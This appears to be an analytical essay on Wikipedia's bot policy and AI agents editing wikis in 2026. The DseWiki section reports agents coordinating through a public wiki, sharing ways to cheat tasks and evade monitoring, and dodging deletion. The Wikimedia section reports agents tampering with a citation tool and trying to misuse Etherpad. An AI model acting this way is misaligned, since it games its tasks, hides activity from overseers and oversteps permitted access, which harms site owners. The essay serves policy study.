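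Much of the press coverage was about the agent's blog. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quoted the agent's complaint about being "interrogated about whether I was real enough" to have chosen its articles. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* reported a more self-critical post, which said the block exposed a "motivated reasoning failure mode" in how the agent had handled Wikipedia's policies. The agent also posted about the dispute on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

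Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience on Wikipedia. Even this vague admission makes the posts poor evidence that the agent complained of its own accord. There is also some reason to doubt that the talk page complaint was independent. An editor who searched the agent's code on GitHub found evidence that the operator had changed it during the dispute, so the operator was apparently following the agent's argument with editors.

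Some editors wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be an AI agent. One of them answered that this made no difference to how Wikipedia should proceed. That is right about blocking, but the distinction matters more for judging the operator, because a person who only pretended to run an agent would have written every word of the complaint.

Under the bot policy, Jacobs is responsible for the edits whether he or the agent chose the articles. The agent argued on its blog that it fitted no role on Wikipedia because it was "not quite a bot" and "not quite a person", and talk pages and appeals assume someone who can be reasoned with. Talk pages and appeals do assume this, but for a bot that person is the operator. Jacobs could have registered his own account and answered the questions.

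### HermeneuticMind

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on the administrators' noticeboard. According to The Wikipedian, it was making AI-generated edits to a range of articles and ignoring warnings. It used residential proxies, which pass traffic through home internet connections so that it seems to come from ordinary households. The account stopped editing after the report and was eventually blocked.

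HermeneuticMind disclosed nothing, and The Wikipedian does not name an operator. It was also less certain that HermeneuticMind was a machine than it was for TomWikiAssist, which had confirmed it. The style of a text can suggest that a language model wrote it, but it cannot show whether a person decided to publish it. Someone who pasted a chatbot's answers into articles and ignored their talk page would have left much the same evidence. The administrators did not have to settle this, because an editor who keeps adding such text despite warnings is disruptive either way.

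Style can also lead patrollers to mistake people for AI agents. Suppose that 1 in 200 new accounts is an agent, and that a patroller recognises 90% of the agents but also suspects 2% of the humans. Out of 10,000 new accounts, the patroller would suspect 45 agents and 199 people, so about four in five suspects would be human. I made up these rates, but as long as agents are rare, even a small error rate will produce many false suspicions. It therefore makes sense to ask editors whether they are automated before drawing a conclusion, although this helps only if they answer honestly.

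These two cases are also weak evidence of how many agents edit Wikipedia, because editors can count only the ones they notice. Both accounts wrote prose in a style volunteers had learned to recognise. An agent with a less recognisable style, or one that made small factual corrections, might have gone unnoticed.

### The editors' debate

Editors had been discussing the problem in a Village Pump thread since mid-February, before they noticed either account. The thread, titled "AI agents are coming - what's the current state of protection?", had over 140 comments from more than 36 people by the time The Wikipedian described it. One participant called emerging AI "an existential threat to the project today", while others were deliberately calm.

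Wikipedia editors disagreed about whether the rule against bot-like editing covers agents that work at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist seems to have done. Either way, the bot policy's definition of a bot covers such agents.

It is harder to find out that no person is deciding. One participant bet that anyone in the thread could build an agent that would edit Wikipedia undetected. If so, a new rule that named agents would not help much with hidden ones. It might still help with people like Jacobs, who apparently did not mean to conceal anything and might have applied for approval if he had known he needed it.

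Operators also have a reason not to disclose that an editor is a machine. TomWikiAssist lost its account after confirming that it was an agent. HermeneuticMind lost its account too, even though it said nothing, but an agent that hides successfully can go on editing. Operators of ordinary bots still have a reason to come forward, because they may get permission to continue. The operator of an agent that writes articles would gain almost nothing by disclosing it, since the March 2026 guideline bars the agent's text. The operator of an agent that repaired dead links would have more reason to apply for approval.

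### DseWiki

The largest known case was on a much smaller site, DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that accepts edits from the public. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the site had received about 20 edits in the ten years before OpenAI's agents began posting there in May 2026.

The agents were working on timed web research tasks. They used the wiki as a message board, leaving answers and links for one another, and some also shared ways to cheat on the tasks and avoid monitoring. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, while the researchers who found them counted roughly 17,000 there and 18,000 across all the sites they examined. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* includes all these figures, which are compatible.

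This timeline combines SiliconANGLE's dates with those that Willison (2026) gives in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents post test links on the sandbox page of UseModWiki, another wiki |
| 24 May | Agents make their first edits on DseWiki |
| 2 June | A moderator notices the edits and cleans them up as spam |
| 16 June | Activity rises sharply, with about 13,000 edits over the next week |
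| 19 June | Agents make backup copies of pages as the moderator deletes them |
| 21 June | Someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco browses the site |
| 22 June | The editing stops |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last burst of edits on a different topic |
| 4 September | The researchers publish their report |
| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges the incident |

The moderator noticed the edits within nine days, quick for a wiki that hardly anyone used. But about three-quarters of the edits came after that, in the week from 16 June, and deleting pages did not stop the agents. The editing stopped the day after the visits from OpenAI's network, which suggests that the company shut the agents down. On DseWiki, detection was of limited use until the people responsible for the agents knew about the problem.

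The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, an average of fewer than five edits per name on DseWiki. When a bot is faulty on English Wikipedia, people look through its account's other edits. On DseWiki, that would have led from one bad edit to perhaps four more.

Wikipedia's usual speed limit would not have made much difference either. The 13,000 edits averaged about one and a half a minute over six days, a rate English Wikipedia would normally allow a single approved bot. They stood out on DseWiki because the site had almost no other activity.

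About half the names referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". These names were an unreliable form of disclosure, because anyone could have chosen one, and "OpenAIResearcher" sounds more like a human employee than a program. The messages were more informative, because in them the agents described themselves and each other as agents.

### How outsiders found the agents

In July, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and fellow researchers Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen then searched the internet for other traces of AI agents. Their search brought DseWiki's edits to public attention.

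The researchers asked Kimi K3, a language model, to list kinds of website where agents might be able to post, then investigated its suggestions with a script. The suggestions included forums and early wikis. The researchers found the activity on DseWiki in late August. Its moderator had deleted many of the pages, and without the wiki's edit history the researchers would have had much less to study. They used that history to rebuild the deleted pages, then published them.

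Seetharaman and Satter, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, reported that the researchers recognised the editors as agents by their superhuman speed and their intense focus on technical questions of the sort that AI companies use in tests. Connecting them to OpenAI took other evidence, some of it much stronger than the rest:

- The account names were weak evidence, since anyone could have made them up.
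- About 98.5% of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do a great many other companies.
- There was related traffic from ChatGPT-User, the service that fetches web pages for ChatGPT. This is more specific, although ordinary ChatGPT users can also cause it to visit a page.
- People on OpenAI's own network looked at the site, and the editing stopped the next day. This is the best of the outside evidence, because a hoaxer could not easily have arranged it.

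Together, this evidence was strong, but only OpenAI could confirm it. Wikipedia's patrollers would have had less evidence. Most of them can't see the internet addresses of registered accounts, so they could not have noticed that nearly all the edits came from one cloud service.

Other people soon found more sites. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described a wiki about chemistry that a high school teacher had set up. Agents edited it nearly 30 times from May to July, posting links that other agents could use in their own tasks. That is about one edit every two or three days, and a person could easily have made as many. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported the next day that volunteers were still finding sites.

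Like the DseWiki report, these discoveries depended on people knowing what to look for. The teacher's wiki had hosted some of the edits for months before researchers connected them with the others. A teacher who found a few odd links probably could not have made that connection alone.

### When OpenAI acknowledged the edits

Reuters, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the DseWiki incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. It also reported that some OpenAI investigators had wanted to investigate the broader pattern of such activity but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. An OpenAI spokesperson called claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation "false". The spokesperson declined to discuss the researchers' findings before seeing their report, which Reuters and the researchers had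 refused to share in advance.

OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" the next day in a statement on X, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* printed in full. OpenAI said that its agents had written to several internet sites, and that it had considered this a case of misalignment (AI behaviour that departs from what people intended) "similar to the ones we'd shared" in earlier research publications. It added that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents, and that OpenAI was working on a framework.

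OpenAI acknowledged the incident 76 days after the visits from its network. Those visits don't prove that senior staff understood the incident in June, and the company did not say in its statement when it had learned of it. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI did not immediately answer a question about what it had known or why it had waited.

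OpenAI contrasted the wiki incident with the Hugging Face breach, which it had treated as a security incident, immediately working with Hugging Face and disclosing the breach publicly the next day. The wiki's moderator had to delete pages however OpenAI classified the incident, but the classification can affect whether the owner of a small wiki is told what happened. A company will normally contact whoever was affected by a security incident, while a general description in a research paper may never reach them.

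People also disagreed about how serious the episode was. The researchers found efforts to tamper with the wiki itself, which Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, considered a hacking attempt. OpenAI disputed that description. Willison was puzzled by the idea of a cover-up, because the evidence was on public websites. But it had been there for about three months before the researchers found it.

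According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), the European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from OpenAI but would not say when the report arrived. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the most severe ones within two days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not have covered these events.

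### The Wikimedia Foundation's findings

These reports led the Wikimedia Foundation to search its own sites, focusing on agents that OpenAI operated. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the results on 5 October. They are the best evidence so far of what such agents did on the platforms that host Wikipedia.

The Foundation found edits to its wikis by agents it believes OpenAI operated, and published a list of them. Almost all were tests in sandboxes, pages that editors set aside for experiments. Greig describes the edits as "not published", which could suggest that the software never saved them. But the Foundation said only that they "were not published to pages with visibility to general readers", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

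A few more worrying edits changed the configuration of a citation tool, and the Foundation believes they were potentially malicious attempts to use the tool to fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to compromise and misuse the Foundation's public Etherpad, a shared note-taking tool.

Nobody had asked for approval for any of the edits. English Wikipedia lets operators make a few slow test edits in a sandbox without applying, so some of these may not have needed approval, but the changes to the citation tool went well beyond testing. An operator testing an ordinary bot also knows what the bot is doing and can answer questions about it. Here, the Foundation had to work out months later whose program had made the edits.

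Some agents, also probably OpenAI's, left notes on Etherpad about their tasks, but this did not seem to lead to coordination. The Foundation found no evidence that agents had used its systems to coordinate, as they had on DseWiki, or that anyone had compromised its systems or data. These findings cover only the activity the Foundation was able to identify.

The agents also read far more than they wrote. They made millions of automated requests, crawled millions of pages (mostly on Wikidata and Wikimedia Commons), and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which people use to search Wikidata. The Foundation said this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. During the outage, half of all outside queries timed out, and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill*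 (2026).

Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026), a Reuters report, goes further than the Foundation in one place, saying that the agents' activity seemed to have triggered the outage. The Foundation's cautious wording is safer. The effect of the queries depends on how close together they came, since 300,000 queries would average about 3.5 a second over one day but only one every 43 seconds over five months. Some queries also take much more computing than others. The Foundation's incident page for the outage is dated 13 May, two days after the agents' test edits on UseModWiki, so OpenAI's agents were probably active at the time, but this does not show that they caused it.

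Automated reading in large volumes costs money, and bot approval does little to control that cost, because programs that only read pages don't need approval. In 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024. The people who pay for the servers have as much reason to want to know who runs these programs as editors have to want to know who made an edit.

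Deckelmann was concerned about "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity" (Muncaster, 2026, *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*) and wanted AI companies to make their agents easy for websites to identify. The Foundation has its own security staff and server records, yet it published its findings almost five months after the outage, and only after outside researchers had exposed similar activity elsewhere. The moderator of DseWiki and the chemistry teacher had far fewer resources.

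OpenAI did not answer The Record's request for comment. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Reuters that the company appreciated the Foundation's "detailed findings", was working with it to analyse the activity and would continue to share relevant information. Pusateri did not confirm or dispute in this reply that the agents were OpenAI's. The Foundation had said only that it believed they were, and OpenAI's own records are probably the best way to find out.

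## Whether these rules can govern AI agents

As far as anyone has reported, no operator sought approval for any of the AI agents that edited public wikis in 2026. Those cases show what happens when operators ignore the bot rules, but not whether the rules would work for an agent whose operator followed them.

There is a reasonable argument that they would. For about two decades English Wikipedia has let programs edit without a person deciding on each edit, and a fairly small number of volunteers have mostly kept the damage tolerable. If their method also suits AI agents, other sites could copy it. The argument has six premises:

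- The operator can describe the task in advance.
- A trial predicts how the program will behave later.
- A known person answers for the program.
- The site logs the program's actions, and people can undo them cheaply.
- Other people can stop the program.
- Reviewers can keep up.

A strong premise can make up for a weak one. For example, a short trial is enough for a bot whose mistakes anyone can undo in two clicks. But an agent that chooses its own tasks weakens several premises at once.

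### Describing the task and testing the program

Most operators of ordinary bots could easily describe the task because they had to specify it to write the program. Even so, Wikidata's editors approved 24 requests that did not make clear what the bot would do.

An agent can run without such a specification. Bryan Jacobs told TomWikiAssist to contribute to whatever it found interesting, an instruction that would have given reviewers almost nothing to assess.

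The premise holds much better for an agent that chooses only how to carry out its task. For example, an operator could apply for permission to have an agent repair dead links in articles about rivers, and let it decide where to look for replacements. Reviewers could judge the results even if they couldn't predict the method. The site could also enforce part of the task description by letting the account edit only certain pages, which is safer than trusting the agent to follow its instructions.

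A trial is an imperfect guide to how a bot will behave later, since 50 edits without an error are consistent with an error rate of almost 6%. But an ordinary bot at least runs the same code after its trial. An agent may treat the same page differently on different days, and its behavior can change when a company updates the model or when the agent reads something new. According to The Wikipedian, a string of text briefly stopped TomWikiAssist, and a vandal might find text with worse effects. No one can check a language model by reading it line by line, as Anomie did with the date bot's code.

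Automatic tests do not fill this gap. In spring 2026 OpenStreetMap's developers discussed how to handle low-effort, AI-written changes to its website's code. Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, had meant to suggest being stricter with submissions that failed the automatic checks, but found from the data that most AI submissions passed.

Machine learning alone does not put a program beyond these rules. Nobody can read ClueBot NG's neural network either, but the bot can only revert an edit and leave a message. Automoderator's job is just as narrow. Chris Albon, who runs machine learning at the Wikimedia Foundation, told a panel at the Wikimania conference in July 2026 that each community sets its own threshold for the tool, and recalled a figure of about 0.985 for the Turkish edition (transcript at archive.tw, 2026). Volunteers can measure how often such a program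 is wrong because it makes the same kind of decision over and over, but an agent that might write an article one day and change a template the next has no single error rate to measure.

### Answering for the program

Every AI agent has a person who started it, and others can ask that person to repair any damage it does. Wikipedia's rule is simple to apply to agents because it requires operators to repair a bot's damage even if no one could have foreseen it.

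*Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) explains that tort law, which decides who must pay for harm, can generally assign responsibility if the user controlled what the system did or if the developer could foresee the harm. AI agents make both conditions harder to meet, so it may be hard to hold anyone at fault. A wiki's community can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding only who has to fix the page.

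The premise that operators will respond to complaints is weaker for AI agents, because someone who sends an agent to a site where they have never edited has no editing record to lose and risks very little by ignoring complaints.

Agents can also start other agents. *Operational Agency* (2026) describes commercial tools in which one user instruction starts a team of sub-agents that act without asking the user to confirm each step. The paper argues that if the developer's design hides these actions from the user, the user's failure to intervene should not excuse the developer. Under Wikipedia's rule, the operator would still be responsible but could hardly repair the sub-agents' edits without knowing which edits they had made.

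### Undoing and stopping

MediaWiki logs an agent's edits just as it logs anyone else's, and people can revert them just as easily. The premise that people can see and undo edits therefore holds about as well for agents as for bots on a wiki, with much the same exceptions. Anybot's errors were hard to spot for anyone who didn't know about algae, and errors in a language model's fluent text can be hard to spot in the same way.

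Many agents also act outside wikis. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), in an update on safeguards, notes that AI systems can now make purchases and send emails. A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose that a program takes *n* actions before someone stops it and gets a share *e* of them wrong. Undoing each mistake costs *u*, and some harm *h* remains even afterwards. Then

expected damage = *n* × *e* × (*u* + *h*)

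If a bot makes 1,200 edits in an hour and gets 1% wrong, someone has to find and revert 12 edits. Reverting them takes 12 minutes at a minute each, and usually little harm remains. If an agent with the same error rate makes 1,200 payments of $50 each and nobody can recover the money, the 12 mistakes cost $600. If it sends 1,200 emails, 12 people will have read something they should not have.

Light oversight, in which programs act first and people check some of the results later, therefore works only when *h* is small. When *h* is large, reverting doesn't help much, so it is safer to have a person confirm each action before it takes effect.

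*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on legal liability, proposes building such confirmation steps into agents. Its examples include personal agents that allegedly committed their users to major sponsorship payments. The paper also argues that asking for permission once, at setup, does little after an agent has been acting for some time. Wikipedia's bot approval is also a one-time permission, though supervision continues afterward. It has worked partly because approved bots mostly do things that people can undo.

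Some actions on a wiki are not fully reversible either. TomWikiAssist published its operator's full name, which readers may remember even after it is deleted from the page. Restoring the citation tool that agents had reconfigured would prevent further misuse but could not retrieve any data an agent had already obtained through it.

A site's administrators can stop an agent there about as well as they can stop a bot, because a block doesn't require the program to follow instructions. But a block covers only one account on one site. TomWikiAssist kept posting elsewhere after its block, which did Wikipedia no harm. On DseWiki, however, agents used thousands of names and kept editing while a moderator deleted their pages. To turn off the program itself, administrators need its operator or the company that runs it.

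### Whether volunteers can keep up

English Wikipedia has just over 800 administrators, down from almost 1,800 in 2011. The number of contributors has stayed around 40,000 since 2010. The encyclopedia grew from 1 million articles in 2006 to 7 million in May 2025, so there are now about 8,750 articles per administrator.

These figures come from *What 20 Million Bans Reveal About The Stress On Wikipedia's Volunteers* (Techdirt, 2026), by Ryan McGrady, a researcher and longtime Wikipedia volunteer. The article presents his findings from *The block log* (2025), a study of all 20 million blocks on English Wikipedia over two decades.

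The total number of blocks is a poor measure of human work, because administrators' bots now block large numbers of proxies (services that hide where an editor is connecting from) before anyone misuses them. One of these bots, ST47ProxyBot, has made more blocks than any other account in the site's history, so McGrady excluded proxy blocks when studying why administrators blocked people. Vandalism was once the reason for most blocks but now accounts for only about a quarter. Administrators increasingly gave general reasons such as "disruption", and their blocks lasted longer on average.

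McGrady takes this as a sign of strain, but he also offers a more mundane explanation for part of it, which is that administrators can select "disruption" from a list of ready-made reasons. The uneven division of the work is more worrying. For many years the most active tenth of administrators made about 80% of the blocks. Their share fell to 37% in 2024, largely because one prolific administrator's activity changed, and a system that one volunteer can affect that much has little spare capacity.

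Other editions face the same problem. *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026) covers administrators on 284 Wikipedias since 2018. More than half of these editions gained administrators, but almost two-thirds of the highly active ones lost them. The paper attributes the decline mainly to weak recruitment, since administrators were not leaving at an unusual rate. Potential candidates often knew little about the role, or faced unclear requirements and a stressful selection process.

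In 2024, only 21 of the 284 Wikipedia editions had at least 20 active administrators a month, even counting those with a single logged action as active. On the other 263, a few busy agents could easily take up most of the administrators' time.

Neither study measured how much time people spend reviewing bots, but agents could increase it. Suppose English Wikipedia approved 300 agents, about the number of flagged bots it has now, and each needed a new 250-edit trial every two months because its model had changed. At half a minute per edit, checking those trials would take 3,750 hours a year, roughly two full-time jobs.

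Articles take far longer to check. If 100 unapproved agents each wrote ten a day, and a person needed half an hour to compare each article with its sources, checking them all would take 500 hours a day. According to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), the English edition's AI Cleanup project has over 200 registered volunteers. Each would have to work about two and a half hours every day to keep up.

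Checking what agents did is also expensive for companies with complete records. Bot Mutiny reported that OpenAI was reviewing 50 petabytes of records for unintended activity by its agents, and that the company put the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

Programs can do some of the reviewing, as ClueBot NG and the proxy-blocking bots already do. McGrady expects preemptive proxy blocking to expand because of AI agents. But this blocking sometimes stops people who want to help, which is a problem for a project that is short of recruits. Software is also less reliable at harder checks. Albon said an AI tool for verifying sources, shown just before Wikimania, was great in some ways but not perfect. Others there were less impressed.

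### Should a wiki admit agents?

Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, said at Wikimania that people would probably start using AI bots on Wikipedia, "subject to community approval". The case for extending approval to AI agents is strongest for narrow tasks such as repairing dead links, which the March 2026 guideline on AI-generated text does not rule out. Approval would give other editors a description of the task and an operator to contact. Reviewers could approve an agent with a particular model and ask for a new trial when the model changes.

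The usual objection is that requiring approval restrains only honest operators, since dishonest ones will not apply. Norman made a similar point about AI policies for OpenStreetMap's code, writing that documents "will only help those willing to be helped".

Even so, the approval requirement makes blocking simple. An administrator who finds an unapproved agent, as happened with TomWikiAssist, does not have to prove harm by checking the sources of dozens of articles.

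The reply works less well against an agent that hides. The German Wikipedia had to consider this problem in February 2026, when its editors voted 208 to 108 to ban AI tools that edit without a human reviewing each change, as well as most AI-generated text. One critic said the ban was "not enforceable" without detection methods. The new policy allows blocks only when the evidence is very clear, which protects people who merely write like a language model but also helps agents that are hard to recognise. The English Wikipedia's bot policy is less cautious and allows a soft block on suspicion.

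Judging editors by their conduct, whatever tools they use, removes the need to detect AI agents, and honest newcomers don't have to prove they are human. This also fits how Wikipedia treats people, who don't need permission before their first edit.

However, a rule about conduct takes effect only after something has gone wrong. Mz7 raised this objection in the Huggle debate, and it is more serious when one operator can run many accounts. If an administrator needs to see ten bad edits before blocking an account, an operator with 100 accounts can make 1,000 bad edits. On DseWiki, the agents averaged fewer than five edits per name, so this test would have missed most of the names. The rule is still the best one available for agents that nobody can identify, but it would be a poor replacement for approval where someone is willing to apply for it.

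In June 2026, Wales proposed a more restrictive approach: agents should not edit directly, because "you can't really trust it enough", but could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*). He said that language models' habit of making things up had improved but was still "very, very bad". This does not necessarily conflict with what he said at Wikimania a month later, since an approved AI bot need not edit articles. The decision belongs to Wikipedia's editors.

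At the same panel, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, described a possible experiment. A mid-sized wiki would choose one narrow task, such as having agents read articles and file structured reports on those articles' talk pages when sources disagree. The Foundation's strategy is broadly similar. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* (Bjork-James, 2026) reports that the Foundation has decided to use AI to support editors and readers, not to generate content.

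The main advantage of this approach is that a mistaken report doesn't mislead the article's readers, though it can still waste an editor's time. Suppose agents file 1,000 reports a day and each takes three minutes to check. If one in five is right, editors spend 50 hours finding 200 real problems, or 15 minutes per problem. If four in five are right, they spend less than four minutes per problem. Reporting agents would therefore need a measured error rate too. An agent that posts on talk pages is also still a bot under English Wikipedia's rules. But this is a sensible place to start, because a wiki could try a few dozen reports and stop if they weren't helpful.

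The Wikimedia Foundation argued in October 2026 that the companies must do more. It wrote that the burden of securing AI systems was "falling onto everyone else, including smaller organizations", as Greig reported. At a minimum, it wanted site owners to be able to "easily identify, and choose how they interact with" these systems.

This position is strongest where the company runs the agents, as OpenAI did on DseWiki. OpenAI had the records and could stop every agent at once, while the moderator could only delete pages. It is fairer, and less work overall, for one company to identify its own traffic than for thousands of small sites to recognise it.

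It is less clear what a model's developer should do about agents that other people run. TomWikiAssist used Anthropic's model, but its instructions came from Jacobs. Wales expects a growing number of people to run agents on their own machines, where a developer may see little of what the agents do. A duty on companies would therefore reduce volunteers' work but would not replace the operator's responsibility.

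### Identifiers, registration and liability

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would supply some of what is missing, including identifiers that help people recognise an agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Noam Kolt's survey of such ideas, which include labels that show when an agent took part in an activity and identifiers that resemble business registrations. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also describes identifiers for individual instances of a system, which could, for example, distinguish two conversations with the same model. According to the report, all of these ideas are too new for anyone to know whether they will work on a large scale.

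Account names are not enough to identify an agent's operator, because anyone can call an account "OpenAIResearcher". *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) distinguishes unique identifiers from partial ones, which only narrow down the possibilities, and favours identifiers that an agent generates cryptographically, without a central provider. If the agents on DseWiki had used a shared, verifiable identifier for their operator, the moderator could have treated more than 3,700 names as one source. But an agent or operator trying to avoid a block can leave the identifier out unless the site refuses edits without one. A site that required identifiers from everyone would no longer be open to ordinary newcomers.

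Websites would also have to agree on a format. Open Future's *Why Wikimedia Needs a Seat at the Agentic AI Foundation* argues that Wikimedia should be involved in the body that hosts MCP, an open standard for supplying information to agents. MCP is meant to make agents easier to run, so people who run the sites that agents visit have good reason to want a say in the standard.

Kevin Werbach, another legal scholar, proposes registering agents in tiers modelled on company law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, the person or organisation responsible for deploying it, what data it may use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer would get certain legal protections.

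A bot's user page already contains much the same information, and the legal protections would encourage people to register, much as permission to keep editing encourages them to apply for bot approval. But registering an open-ended agent does not make it predictable. If its stated function is "edit interesting articles", reviewers can't test it any better than before.

Existing law covers much less. The European Union requires providers to register certain high-risk AI systems, but these would not normally include an agent that edits an encyclopedia.

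Registration also raises privacy concerns. Companies that sell identity systems for agents generally tie each agent to a verified person or organisation, which would not suit Wikipedia's pseudonymous operators. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines an alternative in China's national identity system for agents. Businesses that deal with an agent do not learn who is behind it, and only a lawfully authorised authority following due process can find out.

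That would protect pseudonymous operators from other users but require them to trust the authority. It also would not by itself ensure that operators answer messages from a wiki's editors.

Liability would give operators or developers something to lose. It could also provide compensation when nobody can undo an action. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Animals Act 1971, so that a user would be the "keeper" of an agent and could be liable for harm without being at fault. However, the paper notes that the keeper may have to know the agent is dangerous to be liable. Users get no warning of this from an agent that has never misbehaved.

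*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) expects courts to treat an agent as an instrument of whoever deploys it. It argues that a deployer who can configure, constrain and shut down the agent probably has enough control to be responsible. This is close to Wikipedia's rule for operators. *Acting with AI* puts more of the duty on developers, who would have to provide ways for people to intervene. Whoever controls the logging would have to keep tamper-evident records of the agent's instructions, actions and approvals. Those records would be most useful on platforms other than wikis, where there may be no public page history. A user who knowingly switched off the confirmation steps might bear more of the blame.

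None of this is settled law. *AI Identity* (2026) found in April that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it was withdrawing its proposed AI Liability Directive. US senators from both parties suggested at a hearing in autumn 2026 that AI companies should be liable for damage their agents cause.

Even a clear liability law might do little for a small wiki. A moderator who spends 20 hours deleting pages has lost no money, and would probably spend longer than that on a lawsuit. A fixed payment for each incident, or a requirement that the company do the cleanup, would be more useful.
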